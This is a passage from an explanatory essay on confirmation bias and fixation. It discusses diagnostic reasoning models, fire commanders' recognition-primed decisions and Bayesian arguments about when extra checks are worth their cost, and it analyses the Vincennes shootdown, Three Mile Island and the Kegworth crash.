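Doctors can also get stuck when they interpret new cues. These cues make the leading diagnosis more or less plausible, but the more plausible it already seems, the less weight the doctor gives them. This creates a feedback loop, because discounting contrary evidence keeps the doctor confident in the diagnosis.

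A simplified calculation shows how the loop can raise confidence in a wrong diagnosis. Suppose the doctor's new estimate is a mixture of what the cues show, which is 0 because they contradict the diagnosis, and an assumption that the diagnosis is right, which counts as 1. A doctor who gives the cues a weight of 0.25 gets:

0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.75

The plausibility has risen from 0.5 to 0.75, although all the evidence was against the diagnosis. If the doctor, now more confident, gives the next cues a weight of only 0.1, the plausibility rises to 0.9. If the doctor had given the first cues a weight of 0.75, the plausibility would have dropped to 0.25, and the doctor would be even more open to the next cues.

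The third process is cultivating an alternative. While the patient fails to improve, another diagnosis becomes more plausible to the doctor, but more slowly when the doctor is confident in the leading one. If the alternative becomes as plausible as the leading diagnosis, the doctor switches to it and starts again with the first steps for the new diagnosis. Another alternative then begins to gain plausibility.

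Morrison and colleagues ran the model with three wrong diagnoses, then the right one, then more wrong ones. They changed only how sharply confidence reduced the weight of new cues. When the reduction was moderate, each wrong diagnosis gained plausibility and then lost it as contrary cues built up, until the simulated doctor reached the right diagnosis and kept it. When the reduction was sharp, the first diagnosis never lost its lead. When confidence had little effect, the doctor quickly dropped the three wrong diagnoses, but then dropped the right one too.

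The doctor abandons the right diagnosis because the supporting evidence arrives too late. Suppose it takes three steps to produce good evidence for the correct diagnosis, and the doctor will switch to a rival diagnosis if that evidence hasn't appeared within five minutes. At two minutes a step, the evidence would take six minutes, so the doctor switches before seeing it. At one minute a step, it takes three minutes, and the doctor keeps the correct diagnosis. In the model, too, speeding up the steps was enough to turn a "vagabond", who abandons diagnoses too soon, into a successful problem solver, and a small difference in pace could decide the outcome.

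Being somewhat reluctant to give up a diagnosis also gives people time to test it. Rudolph and colleagues therefore concluded that confirmation bias, usually considered harmful, can help people solve problems of this kind.

Morrison and colleagues expect vagabonding, or abandoning each idea too soon, to be most likely when the situation is urgent, the stakes are high, information arrives slowly and there are many plausible explanations. A deadline might therefore make some people vagabond and others cling to their first idea. An experiment that reported only the average change in bias could miss both effects. The anaesthesia study can't test the prediction about vagabonding, because all 39 doctors faced the same emergency.

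The researchers built the model to reproduce the patterns Rudolph had seen, so the match is not independent evidence that doctors think this way. They also point out that a doctor in the model can become fixated without a stronger confirmation bias, just by being slower to come up with alternatives. The fixated residents may have had either problem, or both.

### Interruptions

Interruptions could make a wrong diagnosis harder to correct. A doctor who is called away might forget a contrary finding and return to their first idea. By one count, emergency physicians face almost ten interruptions an hour.

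*Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* (Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments with residents in Saudi Arabia. In the first, with 42 residents, the interruptions were word puzzles, and they could reread the case afterwards. The second, with 78 residents, was more realistic. Between the patient's history and the examination results, the interrupted group had to answer requests such as an intern's question about another patient, and they could not go back to the history. In the third, 30 residents did the same task while the computer kept telling them they were behind schedule, however fast they worked.

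Interruptions had no detectable effect on accuracy in any of the experiments. In the second, interrupted residents scored 0.95 out of 2 and the others 0.94, but the interrupted residents took 699 seconds per case, compared with 505 for the others. They were also slower in the other two experiments, though those differences could be due to chance. In 2015, Monteiro and colleagues had also found that interruptions made diagnoses slower but no less accurate.

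Given these results, interruptions are unlikely to have a large effect on accuracy, at least for written cases. The scores in the second experiment varied enough that interruptions could still have lowered accuracy by around 15%. Residents may also have maintained their accuracy by taking extra time, which a real emergency might not allow.

Both groups in the third experiment were under time pressure, so it does not show that time pressure is harmless. Alajaji and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the same procedure lowered accuracy, apparently because residents felt more stress and thought of fewer diagnoses. None of the three experiments compared cases with and without a misleading clue, so they provide little evidence about whether interruptions make a wrong diagnosis harder to give up.

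### What expertise protects against

Al Essa and colleagues think people are open to bias mainly because they lack knowledge. They cite their own earlier experiments, in which misleading information had no effect on doctors who knew which findings distinguish diseases that look alike (in effect, the likelihood ratios). A doctor who knows that the lawyer's irregular liver is much more typical of cirrhosis than of returning prostate cancer can weigh that against his history of cancer. But several years of training don't guarantee this knowledge, since residents in earlier versions of the experiment made errors much like the students'.

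Experience may improve how doctors search for evidence without making them more accurate. Among Mendel's psychiatrists, who had six years of experience on average, the less experienced were more likely to search one-sidedly (a correlation of −0.30). Yet 41% of the psychiatrists gave a wrong final diagnosis, compared with 36% of the students, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system* found that the share of wrong diagnoses linked to bias did not fall steadily with training. The system found signs of at least one bias in 44% of wrong diagnoses by junior residents, 57% of those by senior residents and 51% of those by more advanced pathologists. It detected confirmation bias in fewer than 1% of wrong diagnoses and anchoring in 11%. These figures depend heavily on how the researchers defined each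 bias, and Norman notes that reviewers have failed to agree on which biases are present in a case.

The anaesthesia residents had learned about mucus plugs in training, but 32 of the 39 failed to solve the problem. Rudolph attributes such failures to poor communication and to doctors not questioning their own view of the situation, rather than to weak technical knowledge. This is compatible with Al Essa's emphasis on knowledge, because a written case gives the reader all the findings, and the reader has to know what they mean. In the operating room, the doctor also has to think of the plug, decide to test for it and finish the test while the patient's oxygen is falling.

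## When is it reasonable to stay with the first interpretation?

The anaesthesia residents who jumped from one diagnosis to another did no better than those who fixated on one. The best argument for committing early comes from people who routinely do so in their work.

### How fire commanders decide

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers, with 23 years of experience on average, about difficult incidents they had handled. The researchers expected the officers to describe choosing between options, but the officers rarely felt they had chosen at all. In 127 of the 156 decisions studied, they recognised the situation as a familiar type and did what usually works for it. They compared options side by side in fewer than 12% of the decisions and made most of them in under a minute.

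The researchers called this recognition-primed decision making. As Klein (2008) describes the model, a commander who recognises a situation knows which cues matter, what to expect next, which goals are realistic and what people normally do. The commander then imagines carrying out the usual action. If it would work, they do it. If it would nearly work, they adapt it, and if it wouldn't work, they consider the next most typical action. They take the first workable option instead of looking for the best one, because the fire grows while they think.

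One commander had to secure a semi-conscious woman who was dangling from the supports of a road sign. In less than a minute he rejected two standard pieces of rescue equipment, because they attach from the front and she was face down. He then chose a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders. The belt was too big for her, and she slipped out of it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised only afterwards that he could have used a rope. People who take the first option that seems workable will miss some better ones, and they can also be wrong about what will work.

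Klein reports that the first moves chess players thought of were much better than chance. This supports the model, though chance is an easy standard to beat.

Under the model, commanders should reassess their first interpretation if events don't match their expectations. At a plastics factory, a commander aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke, knowing that the smoke should turn whitish within a minute if the water was reaching the heart of the fire. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was further inside. Another officer sprayed what looked like the source of a house fire, but the water had little effect, and the house became very hot and oddly quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered his crew out. The fire was in the basement, and the floor collapsed within a minute of his order.

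The interviews are good evidence that experienced commanders decide this way, but weak evidence of how often they are right. Klein and colleagues relied on the officers' memories of non-routine incidents, and they studied how the officers decided, not whether they decided correctly. An officer who had explained away the heat and the quiet might have died in the fire and so never been interviewed.

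### When a first impression deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuition, and Klein its successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed about when to trust intuition. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning that what people can observe is reliably related to what happens next. People must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced firefighters usually meet both conditions, but long-term political forecasters do not.

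People can learn the wrong lesson from misleading feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his hunches came true.

People can also overestimate how far their skill extends. Someone who has fought hundreds of house fires may know little about a burning skyscraper whose steel has lost its heat shielding. Kahneman and Klein argue that people can't detect this by introspection, because a skilled intuition and a lucky guess feel the same. Confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, even when the information is poor. They therefore advise judging an intuition by the environment and the person's experience with it.

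By this standard, the chemical plant operator's hunch about the sensor deserves some trust if the maintenance team tells the operator the cause of every alarm soon afterwards. If nobody reports back, or the operator has never seen a real leak, the hunch adds little to the plant's record, which shows that three in four alarms are false.

### Forgetting why one trusts a source

Another defence of the bias is that a mind with limited memory can't easily avoid it. *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning* (Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that people have to judge their sources as well as their hypotheses. It is reasonable to trust a source a little less when it says something implausible.

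In their model, a reliable source is right 75% of the time and an unreliable one 50% of the time, which is no better than a coin toss. Suppose someone begins with a 50% belief in a hypothesis and thinks the source is as likely to be reliable as not. An ideal reasoner tracks the probability of all four combinations. After one report in favour of the hypothesis, these are:

| | Source is reliable | Source is unreliable | Total |
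| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothesis is true | 37.5% | 25% | 62.5% |
| Hypothesis is false | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The two beliefs are now linked. The source has a 60% chance of being reliable if the hypothesis is true, but only a 33% chance if the hypothesis is false. The approximation keeps the overall probabilities, 62.5% that the hypothesis is true and 50% that the source is reliable, but drops the link between them.

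Forgetting the link between the hypothesis and the source's reliability matters when the same source makes a second favourable report. The ideal reasoner remembers that if the hypothesis is false, the source is probably unreliable and could easily repeat itself, and so gives the second report a likelihood ratio of 1.56. A reasoner who has forgotten the link uses 1.67 and becomes slightly too confident.

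The errors build up. Suppose one source makes three reports in favour, and then a new source makes three against. With the same settings, belief in the hypothesis changes as follows:

| Reports so far | Ideal reasoner | Reasoner who drops the link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One in favour | 63% | 63% |
| Two in favour | 72% | 74% |
| Three in favour | 80% | 83% |
| Three in favour, one against | 70% | 74% |
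| Three in favour, two against | 60% | 66% |
| Three in favour, three against | 50% | 58% |

The evidence is evenly balanced, but the second reasoner ends up favouring whatever they heard first. They doubt the new source because it contradicts their belief, forget that this is why they doubt it, and then use the doubt to discount its next report.

Pilgrim and colleagues argue that people have to drop some of the links between their beliefs because there are so many. Someone with 300 yes-or-no beliefs would have to track about 10<sup>90</sup> combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Treating the beliefs as unrelated reduces this to 600 numbers.

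The model predicts that people will be less biased if they consider all the evidence at once. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment in which people chose between two restaurants. A strong early point in one restaurant's favour swayed them when they read the facts one at a time, but not when they saw all the facts together on a page. Other theories also predict this, and Pilgrim and colleagues do not claim that their simple model describes exactly how people reason.

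The model explains how someone with no stake in the answer could become biased, but it does less to excuse the operator. With two explanations and one gauge that may or may not be working, the operator has only four combinations to consider, and they would fit on a scrap of paper. The memory argument is more convincing in a control room with dozens of alarms. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) concludes that existing work of this kind does little to establish whether the bias is rational.

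### Can the bias improve accuracy?

Rollwage and Fleming (2021) go further in *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition*, arguing that the bias is useful when people are good at judging how likely they are to be right. They simulated agents that saw noisy evidence, made a choice, saw more evidence and chose again.

An agent that always gave too much weight to supporting evidence and too little to contrary evidence did worse than an unbiased agent in every setting. At its strongest, this bias cut accuracy from 85% to about 77%. It did the most harm when the early evidence was weak and the later evidence was reliable, as it is for the operator with an ambiguous alarm and a good gauge.

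Another agent was biased only to the extent that it was confident:

weight given to contrary evidence = 1 − bias × 2 × (confidence − 0.5)

An agent with the maximum bias of 1 ignores contrary evidence when it is certain and gives it full weight when it is 50% confident. This agent did almost as well as the unbiased one, and two or three percentage points better when its confidence drew on information that had not gone into its first choice.

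At 75% confidence, the formula gives contrary evidence half its proper weight. As calculated earlier, an operator who weighed the evidence this way would still think a sensor fault slightly more likely after seeing the pressure fall. If a faint smell made the operator uneasy and their confidence dropped to 60%, the gauge reading would get 80% of its proper weight, which is enough to make a leak the more likely explanation.

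But the comparison is unfair to the unbiased agent, which never got to use the extra information. If the smell suggests a leak, the operator should count it as evidence and still give the gauge reading its full weight. An unbiased agent that did this would be at least as accurate as the biased one. The simulation shows that the bias can help an agent that has no better way to use its doubts.

It is also unclear how often people's confidence is accurate enough to rely on. Rollwage and Fleming think it often is, since people quickly notice their own errors in laboratory tasks. Students who recorded their confidence as they answered exam questions were also better at telling which answers to change, according to PsyPost's *Should you rely on first instincts when answering a multiple choice exam*. Kahneman and Klein are more doubtful, but they were writing about professional judgements, where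 people may not learn of their mistakes for a long time.

Deciding efficiently may make confidence less useful. Rosenbaum, Glickman and colleagues found in *The Cognition/Metacognition Trade-Off* that stopping as soon as the evidence reaches a fixed threshold gives the fastest decisions for a given accuracy, but makes people's confidence less accurate.

### What one more check is worth

The simplest argument for staying with the first interpretation is that checking takes time. A check is worth the delay only if its result could change what the operator does.

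Suppose that running a leaking line and shutting down a sound one each carry a loss of 100. The operator is 75% sure of a sensor fault, so keeping the line running without checking further has an expected loss of 25. If they first check the pressure and then act on whichever explanation is then more likely, they miss a leak in 5% of alarms, when the pipe leaks but the pressure stays steady (0.25 × 0.2). They shut down needlessly in another 7.5%, when the sensor is faulty but the pressure happens to be falling (0.75 × 0.1). The expected loss with the check is therefore 12.5.

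| What the operator does | Expected loss, before the cost of delay | Value of the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acts at once on a sensor fault | 25 | |
| Looks at the alarm light first | 25 | 0 |
| Checks the pressure and weighs it properly | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Checks the pressure but gives a contrary reading half its weight | 25 | 0 |

The pressure check is worth making if the average harm from the delay is less than 12.5. If delay does harm only when there is a leak, the check is worth making as long as that harm is less than 50. Looking at the light is never worth any delay, because it is uninformative.

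The same reasoning can justify stopping after one check. If the pressure is steady, the probability of a sensor fault rises to 93%. Even if a second, equally good and independent instrument then pointed to a leak, a sensor fault would still be more likely, at 63%, so checking it alone would be pointless. But if the pressure is falling, the second instrument could change the decision, and checking it would lower the expected loss from 27 to 17.

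An operator who reasons this way will accept a reassuring reading and double-check an alarming one. This would look like confirmation bias to an observer, but it is the best policy if the two mistakes are equally harmful. Investigators therefore can't infer bias just because someone stopped looking early or questioned only the bad news.

The argument does not justify what the operator in the last row of the table did. They spent time reading the gauge but would have acted the same way whatever it showed, so they would have done better not to look. Giving the reading its full weight would have taken little or no extra time. The fire officers also committed early, but the one in the burning house left as soon as the evidence stopped fitting his first interpretation, before he could explain the mismatch.

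How much harm the misreading does depends on the costs of the two errors. Suppose a missed leak still costs 100 but a needless shutdown costs only 20. The operator should then shut the line down whenever the probability of a leak is above one in six. After seeing the pressure fall, the biased operator puts that probability at 49% when it should be 73%. Both figures are well above the threshold, so the operator should shut the line down either way. The operator can therefore underrate the warning badly and still make the right decision, provided they act on the risk of a leak and not on whichever explanation seems likelier.

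## What happened aboard the USS Vincennes in 1988?

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner, which was on a scheduled flight to Dubai, for an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack them. The ship's computers had recorded the aircraft's height, speed and course throughout. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared these recordings with the crew's testimony.

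### Seven minutes

Iran and Iraq were at war, and the US Navy was protecting oil tankers in the Gulf. An Iraqi aircraft had attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake a year earlier, and the Navy had since told its commanders that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. In late June Iran moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. Intelligence reports also warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend.

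On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The ship went after them and opened fire at 06:43 GMT. Four minutes later, Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes behind schedule, and headed towards the battle. When one of the ship's guns jammed, the crew turned the ship so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the consoles. Captain Will Rogers kept his display focused on the boats and relied on an air-warfare adviser beside him for information about aircraft.

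| Time (GMT) | Range (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | The ship's radar detects the aircraft |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | The crew sends the first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The adviser tells headquarters the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
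| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 | Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53 | 15 | 11,000 | Rogers hears soon afterwards that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | 12 | 12,370 | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. He could not wait much longer, because his defensive missiles became less effective inside 10 miles and Iranian aircraft could launch missiles from 13 miles away.

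### A label and a stray signal

The crew first labelled the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy" because standing guidance required that label for everything that took off from Iran. An F-14 and an airliner would both have received it, so the label had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it was not evidence for either one over the other. Bandar Abbas had ten civilian flights scheduled that day. General George Crist, who headed the US command for the region, later said the guidance would be corrected.

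The crew checked for a scheduled flight. *The Fog of War*, a Navy history (Cox, 2018), attributes their failure to find one partly to the dark room, a time-zone difference in the timetable and the flight being late. Because airliners are often late, the lack of a match was weak evidence that the aircraft was a fighter.

The next cue, a transponder reply, seemed much stronger. Aircraft carry transponders that answer radio queries with a code. Airliners reply in a format called Mode III, while military aircraft can also use Mode II. The ship's identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which Navy intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, and announced a possible F-14. A Mode II reply from the aircraft itself would have almost ruled out an airliner, because Airbus had never delivered one that could send such a reply.

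But the reply did not come from Flight 655. The supervisor's device received replies from only one area at a time, and he had to move that area by hand to follow an aircraft. He had left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds after take-off. Atmospheric conditions carried signals unusually far that day, so the investigators thought he had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. With the device set that way, he could have seen the same code whether an F-14 or an airliner had just taken off.

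Another operator, the tactical information coordinator, then queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply. This was a good test because an F-14 that had just sent a Mode II code would probably send it again, whereas an airliner could not send one. The result therefore favoured an airliner, but not conclusively, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes switched off their transponders or used Mode III. According to Crist, the coordinator still became convinced that the aircraft was an F-14.

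The identification soon seemed to have several sources. Operators heard "F-14" over the internal circuit, and one of them added the label to a large shared screen. Some believed the ship's electronic intelligence room had also reported an F-14. The staff there denied it, but the investigators thought the staff probably had raised the first alert. Someone who heard the identification from two or three colleagues could easily have taken this for independent confirmation, when most of those colleagues were repeating what they had heard.

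### "Possible COMAIR"

At about 06:51 an officer who had been watching the aircraft slowly climb jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard. In the experiments described earlier, people asked better questions when they had a specific alternative in mind. The officer had named the right alternative with about three minutes left, but the investigators found no sign that anyone followed it up.

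The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, were tracking the same aircraft. The Vincennes had told them it was an F-14, but two of them identified it as a regular passenger flight. They remembered telling a senior officer, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides decided the aircraft was not a threat because it was not going to pass close to his ship, F-14s were not known for attacking ships, and nobody had detected a fighter's radar.

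Cox goes further, saying that the captain judged the aircraft to be an airliner but kept quiet because he assumed the Vincennes had better information. Either way, people who had heard the same wrong identification could still reject it. But the Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not flying towards it, so we can't tell which difference between the ships mattered.

### No answer

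Rogers said he fired partly because the aircraft did not answer radio warnings. Sources count between nine and 12 warnings. An attacking pilot would probably have ignored them, but an airline pilot might well not have heard them. More than half went out on a military distress frequency, and the Navy briefed crews arriving in the Gulf that commercial aircraft would not answer on it. The rest went out on a civilian emergency frequency. The investigators thought the pilot was probably not listening to it, because he was busy climbing and talking to air traffic controllers.

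The crew's interpretation also affected how they worded their warnings. They addressed some of the warnings on the military frequency to an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14", so even if the airline pilot had heard them, he would have had little reason to think they were meant for him.

The aircraft did not react when the Sides locked its missile radar onto it, which made it somewhat more likely to be an airliner. The lock should have alerted a fighter pilot with a radar warning receiver, which airliners don't normally carry.

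Rogers also ordered a radar lock when the aircraft was 20 miles away. His adviser remembered that the aircraft then seemed to veer towards another American ship, the USS Montgomery. But the aircraft's recorded course changed by less than two degrees, and the recorded button presses suggest that the crew had not yet managed to assign a radar to it.

At the same distance, the adviser wanted to fire. Rogers waited for more than a minute because the ship had not detected any radar signals from the aircraft. This was weak evidence against an attack, since an F-14 can approach with its radar off.

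### The descent that never happened

An airliner leaving for Dubai should climb steadily. An attacking fighter might climb too, but would more likely descend towards its target. The investigators called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

Flight 655 climbed throughout its flight, but once it was about 15 miles from the ship, the tactical information coordinator repeatedly reported that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting. Three other crew members supported his account, though they may not have reached that conclusion independently.

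The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude. His adviser had a console that did, and Crist thought that a quick look at it would have exposed the error. Instead, the adviser passed the report on to Rogers, and later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Checking the console would have been worth the delay, since it would have taken seconds and could have changed the decision.

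The recordings differed so much from the crew's memories that Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for advice. With their help, his team suggested that the coordinator had distorted the information in an "unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario", which they called "scenario fulfillment". In their account, once he was sure an F-14 was attacking, he misperceived or misreported the altitude in a way that fit an attack, without intending to deceive anyone.

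This resembles the coherence-based reasoning described earlier, but it goes further than most of the experiments, in which people discounted or explained away evidence they had perceived correctly. The investigators were also tentative, writing that the coordinator "appears" to have distorted the data and that stress "may" have played a major role. The name describes what seems to have happened but does not show that expectation caused it.

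### Two other explanations for the wrong altitude

The investigators also suggested a simpler mistake. The coordinator may have read out only the range, which others took for altitude, or confused the two numbers on his console. Crist wrote that the coordinator had reported a fall of 1,000 feet per mile, which is what someone would get by reading 11, 10 and 9 miles as 11,000, 10,000 and 9,000 feet. But this mix-up does not explain why two operators remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots, when the aircraft's highest recorded speed was 385.

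Rogers later blamed a track number, the label that ships use to share information about an aircraft. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis based partly on interviews with him, describes how this could have happened:

1. The Vincennes labelled Flight 655 as track 4474, while the Sides labelled it 4131.
2. The Vincennes's computer recognised that both labels referred to the same aircraft and switched to 4131 without alerting anyone.
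3. Another ship gave the unused number 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft more than 100 miles away, which was descending.
4. Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, and an operator typed in that number and read out the A-6's data.

The investigators' timeline provides some support. At 06:52, one console on the Vincennes called up track 4474 for five seconds. It showed an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet, flying at 448 knots, which is close to both speeds operators remembered.

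Dotterway also calculated the correlation between altitude and range in the recorded data. It was −0.29 with the reading for track 4474 and −0.997 without it, as one would expect for a single aircraft climbing steadily as it approached. This confirms that the reading came from a second aircraft, but not that anyone passed it on to Rogers. The timeline also includes only one altitude for that aircraft, which is not enough to show a descent.

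Fogarty's team had concluded that no mix-up of tracks occurred, because no other aircraft shared the number 4131 during the period. That does not rule out Rogers's explanation, which attributes the problem to the old number, 4474. Cox presents that explanation as fact, but also says that Fogarty's investigation accurately depicts what happened. *The Vicennes incident*, a later re-examination of the data, treats it only as a possibility and says that many questions may never be fully answered.

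If Rogers is right, the crew gave him accurate data about the wrong aircraft, an A-6, and there is less reason to think that anyone misperceived the data. Expectation could still have played a part, since the same readout would have shown that the A-6 was 110 miles away. Both explanations could also be true, because one person may have read out the A-6's data while another confused range with altitude.

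The surviving records are too incomplete to settle the matter. The recordings show what Flight 655 did and what the ship's main system displayed. But the investigators could not recover what Rogers and his adviser had called up on their consoles, and their list of recorded circuits does not include the one that carried the reports of descent. Accounts of what people said on that circuit therefore rely on memory, which was unreliable. Several operators recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet at or before the time the missile hit. The investigators traced one of these memories to the aircraft's altitude about half a minute after the hit, when it was falling into the sea.

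### Did the errors matter?

Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted that the crew had made mistakes but did not think they were critical. In his endorsement of the Department of Defense report, he argued that even without the F-14 identification, the crew would have faced an unidentified, possibly hostile aircraft heading straight for a ship in battle. He argued that an attacker could have sent a civilian code or flown in a civilian air corridor, and could have attacked even from 13,000 feet. Crowe added that only 20 to 30 seconds had passed between the first report of descent and the decision to fire, and judged that Rogers had acted reasonably.

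Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci agreed, saying that the errors were not crucial individually and did not seem decisive even together, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

Others who reviewed the case were less sure. Crist supported Rogers's decision but thought the final report of descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty's team wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer system.

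A calculation with invented numbers shows how both views could be partly right. Suppose that Rogers initially thinks an F-14 and an airliner are equally likely. He treats the military code as 20 times as likely to come from an F-14. A climb is five times as likely from an airliner, and a descent five times as likely from an F-14. If the cues are independent, the probability of an F-14 is:

| | Rogers hears that it is climbing | Rogers hears that it is descending |
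| --- | --- | --- |
| He believes the military code | 80% | 99% |
| He knows the code came from elsewhere | 17% | 83% |

With these numbers, Carlucci is right about each error on its own, since correcting just one would leave an F-14 the more likely explanation. But he is wrong about their combined effect, because correcting both would make an F-14 unlikely. The top row also shows that much of the crew's confidence could have come from sensible reasoning from a false reading. Someone who weighed the altitude perfectly would still have believed the aircraft was an F-14 if they trusted the code.

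Crowe could reply that a 17% chance of an attack is too high for a captain responsible for a ship and its crew. The decision depends on how one weighs the crew's lives against those of the people who might be on an airliner. But more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, and a captain who fired whenever he could not rule out an attack would eventually have hit one.

Rogers may have contributed to the time pressure himself. Cox notes that Rogers had entered Iranian waters in pursuit of the gunboats, a fact the Navy did not disclose at first, and that some fellow officers thought his aggressiveness had created the situation. By the time Flight 655 took off, though, he did have little time to decide.

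Rogers's behaviour is evidence against a further implication of Crowe's argument, that better information would probably not have changed the outcome. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles if the aircraft ignored the warnings, but he waited because one expected sign of an attack was missing. An accurate report that the aircraft was still climbing might have made him wait again.

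## What do other accident investigations show, and how far can they be trusted?

Investigators have described many other accidents in which people, like the crew of the Vincennes, acted on a wrong interpretation for too long. The reasons differed. Reactor operators at Three Mile Island trusted a light that did not measure what they thought it measured. The pilots of an airliner that crashed near Kegworth, England, tried out their diagnosis and it seemed to work. A helicopter pilot probably mistook one distant aircraft for another before a collision over the Potomac River.

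### The open valve at Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, some water pumps stopped at a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve opened to release the pressure building up in the cooling system. The President's Commission on the accident found that the valve failed to close when the pressure fell. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

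The valve's indicator light on the control panel had gone out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. But the light showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal that opened it. It would have gone out whether the valve closed or stuck open, so the light going out had a likelihood ratio of 1, like the alarm light in the chemical plant.

The operators also believed the cooling system had too much water when it had too little. No instrument measured the water level around the core, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the system's pressure. A high level there normally means the system is full, but the stuck valve was at the top of this tank. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed more water into the tank, so the level rose while the system was losing water. The operators'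 training had warned them not to let the tank fill up, because they would then lose control of the pressure. They therefore cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water.

Some evidence did point to an open valve. The pressure stayed low, which was hard to explain if the system was too full. The pipe leading away from the valve also reached 285°F, and an emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign of an open valve. The operators knew the pipe was hot, but they had two other explanations. A valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, so the pipe was often hot anyway, and the relief valve had just opened, so the pipe would need time to cool. Both explanations were sensible at first, but the second became weaker the longer the pipe stayed hot. The shift supervisor later remembered a temperature of around 230°F, which would have been easier to explain away than 285°F.

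At about 6:20 the operators closed a backup valve on the same line, and the leak stopped. Accounts differ on why they did it. An engineer from the company that designed the reactor had asked about the valve on a conference call around that time. One operator credited a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift, but also testified that the operators could think of nothing else to try. If a newcomer quickly saw what the night shift had missed for two hours, the night shift's commitment to its first interpretation probably contributed to the delay. If the operators closed the valve only because they had run out of ideas, we can learn little about bias from it.

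The President's Commission concluded that the operators' mistakes turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious accident. But it also found that failed equipment had made the plant's condition harder to recognise, and that poor training had left the operators unprepared.

### The wrong engine at Kegworth

On 8 January 1989 a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing towards Belfast with 126 people on board when part of a fan blade broke off in its left engine. The aircraft shuddered, and the pilots smelled burning. They shut down the right engine, which was working normally. The left engine lost power as they came in to land, and the aircraft crashed beside a motorway, killing 47 people.

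*Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990) reconstructed the pilots' decisions from the flight recorders. The captain asked which engine was causing the trouble, and the first officer replied, "It's the le... it's the right one." About 19 seconds after the vibration began, the captain told him to throttle back the right engine. Its readings had been steady, while the left engine's fan speed had swung between 99% and 74%. The first officer could not remember afterwards what he had seen. He may have looked at the readings during a six-second lull between surges.

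Throttling back an engine is a reasonable way to test whether it is at fault. Trimble wrote that the captain could properly have reduced power on each engine in turn if the instruments gave no clear answer. The shuddering stopped within two seconds of the pilots closing the right throttle, and the captain noticed less smoke and a weaker smell. He remarked that the engine seemed to be running all right, and the first officer shut down the right engine about two minutes after the vibration began.

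Just before closing the right throttle, the pilots had disconnected the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power automatically. Trimble thought this had most probably let the left engine stop surging. The pilots may therefore have stopped the shuddering, as they believed, but by disconnecting the autothrottle rather than by closing the right throttle.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how convincing it would have been when the shuddering stopped. Suppose the pilots were 60% sure that the right engine was at fault. If it was, closing its throttle would stop the shuddering 90% of the time. If the left engine was at fault, they would expect the shuddering to stop at that moment only 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 9, which raises their confidence to 93%. But if they had known that disconnecting the autothrottle could stop the shuddering in 60% of cases with a faulty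 left engine, the ratio would have been 1.5, and their confidence should have risen only to 69%. They would then have had good reason to do a second test, such as opening the right throttle again to see whether the shuddering came back.

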